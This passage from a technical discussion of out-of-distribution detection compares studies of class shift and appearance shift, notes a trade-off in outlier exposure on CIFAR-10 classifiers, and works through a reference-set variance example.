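The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) concludes that existing detectors rely mostly on changes in appearance, which fits their lower scores in OpenOOD's harder test. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) separates changes in class from changes in appearance by grouping subsets of ImageNet-21k according to each. Detectors did best when the change in class was large and the change in appearance small. The AUROC of two methods, GradNorm and RankFeat, hardly varied with the size of the change in class.

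The two studies differ on whether a change in appearance helps or hinders detection. The effect probably depends on the test. A change that affects only the OOD images can make them easier to detect, while one that affects the ID images causes false alarms.

The training task may affect how often such alarms occur. Frozen MAE features must encode colour, so they may react more strongly to new lighting than SimCLR features, which are trained to ignore random colour changes. This is an inference from the two losses, not a measured result.

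Training a classifier to be uncertain about outliers, a method called outlier exposure, can make it less accurate. Li, Lu and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without. The one with outlier exposure was better at detecting new classes on most tests, but its classification accuracy was more than 10% lower on images of known classes with a changed appearance.

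A simpler remedy is to add known-class images from the new scanner, or in the new lighting, to the reference set. In the example with 20 shifted directions, an equal mix of old and new images raises the variance in each of those directions from 1 to 3.25. The average squared distance of the images in new lighting is then 768, the same as for the old images. But an unfamiliar class that differs from the known ones mainly in those 20 directions becomes harder to detect.
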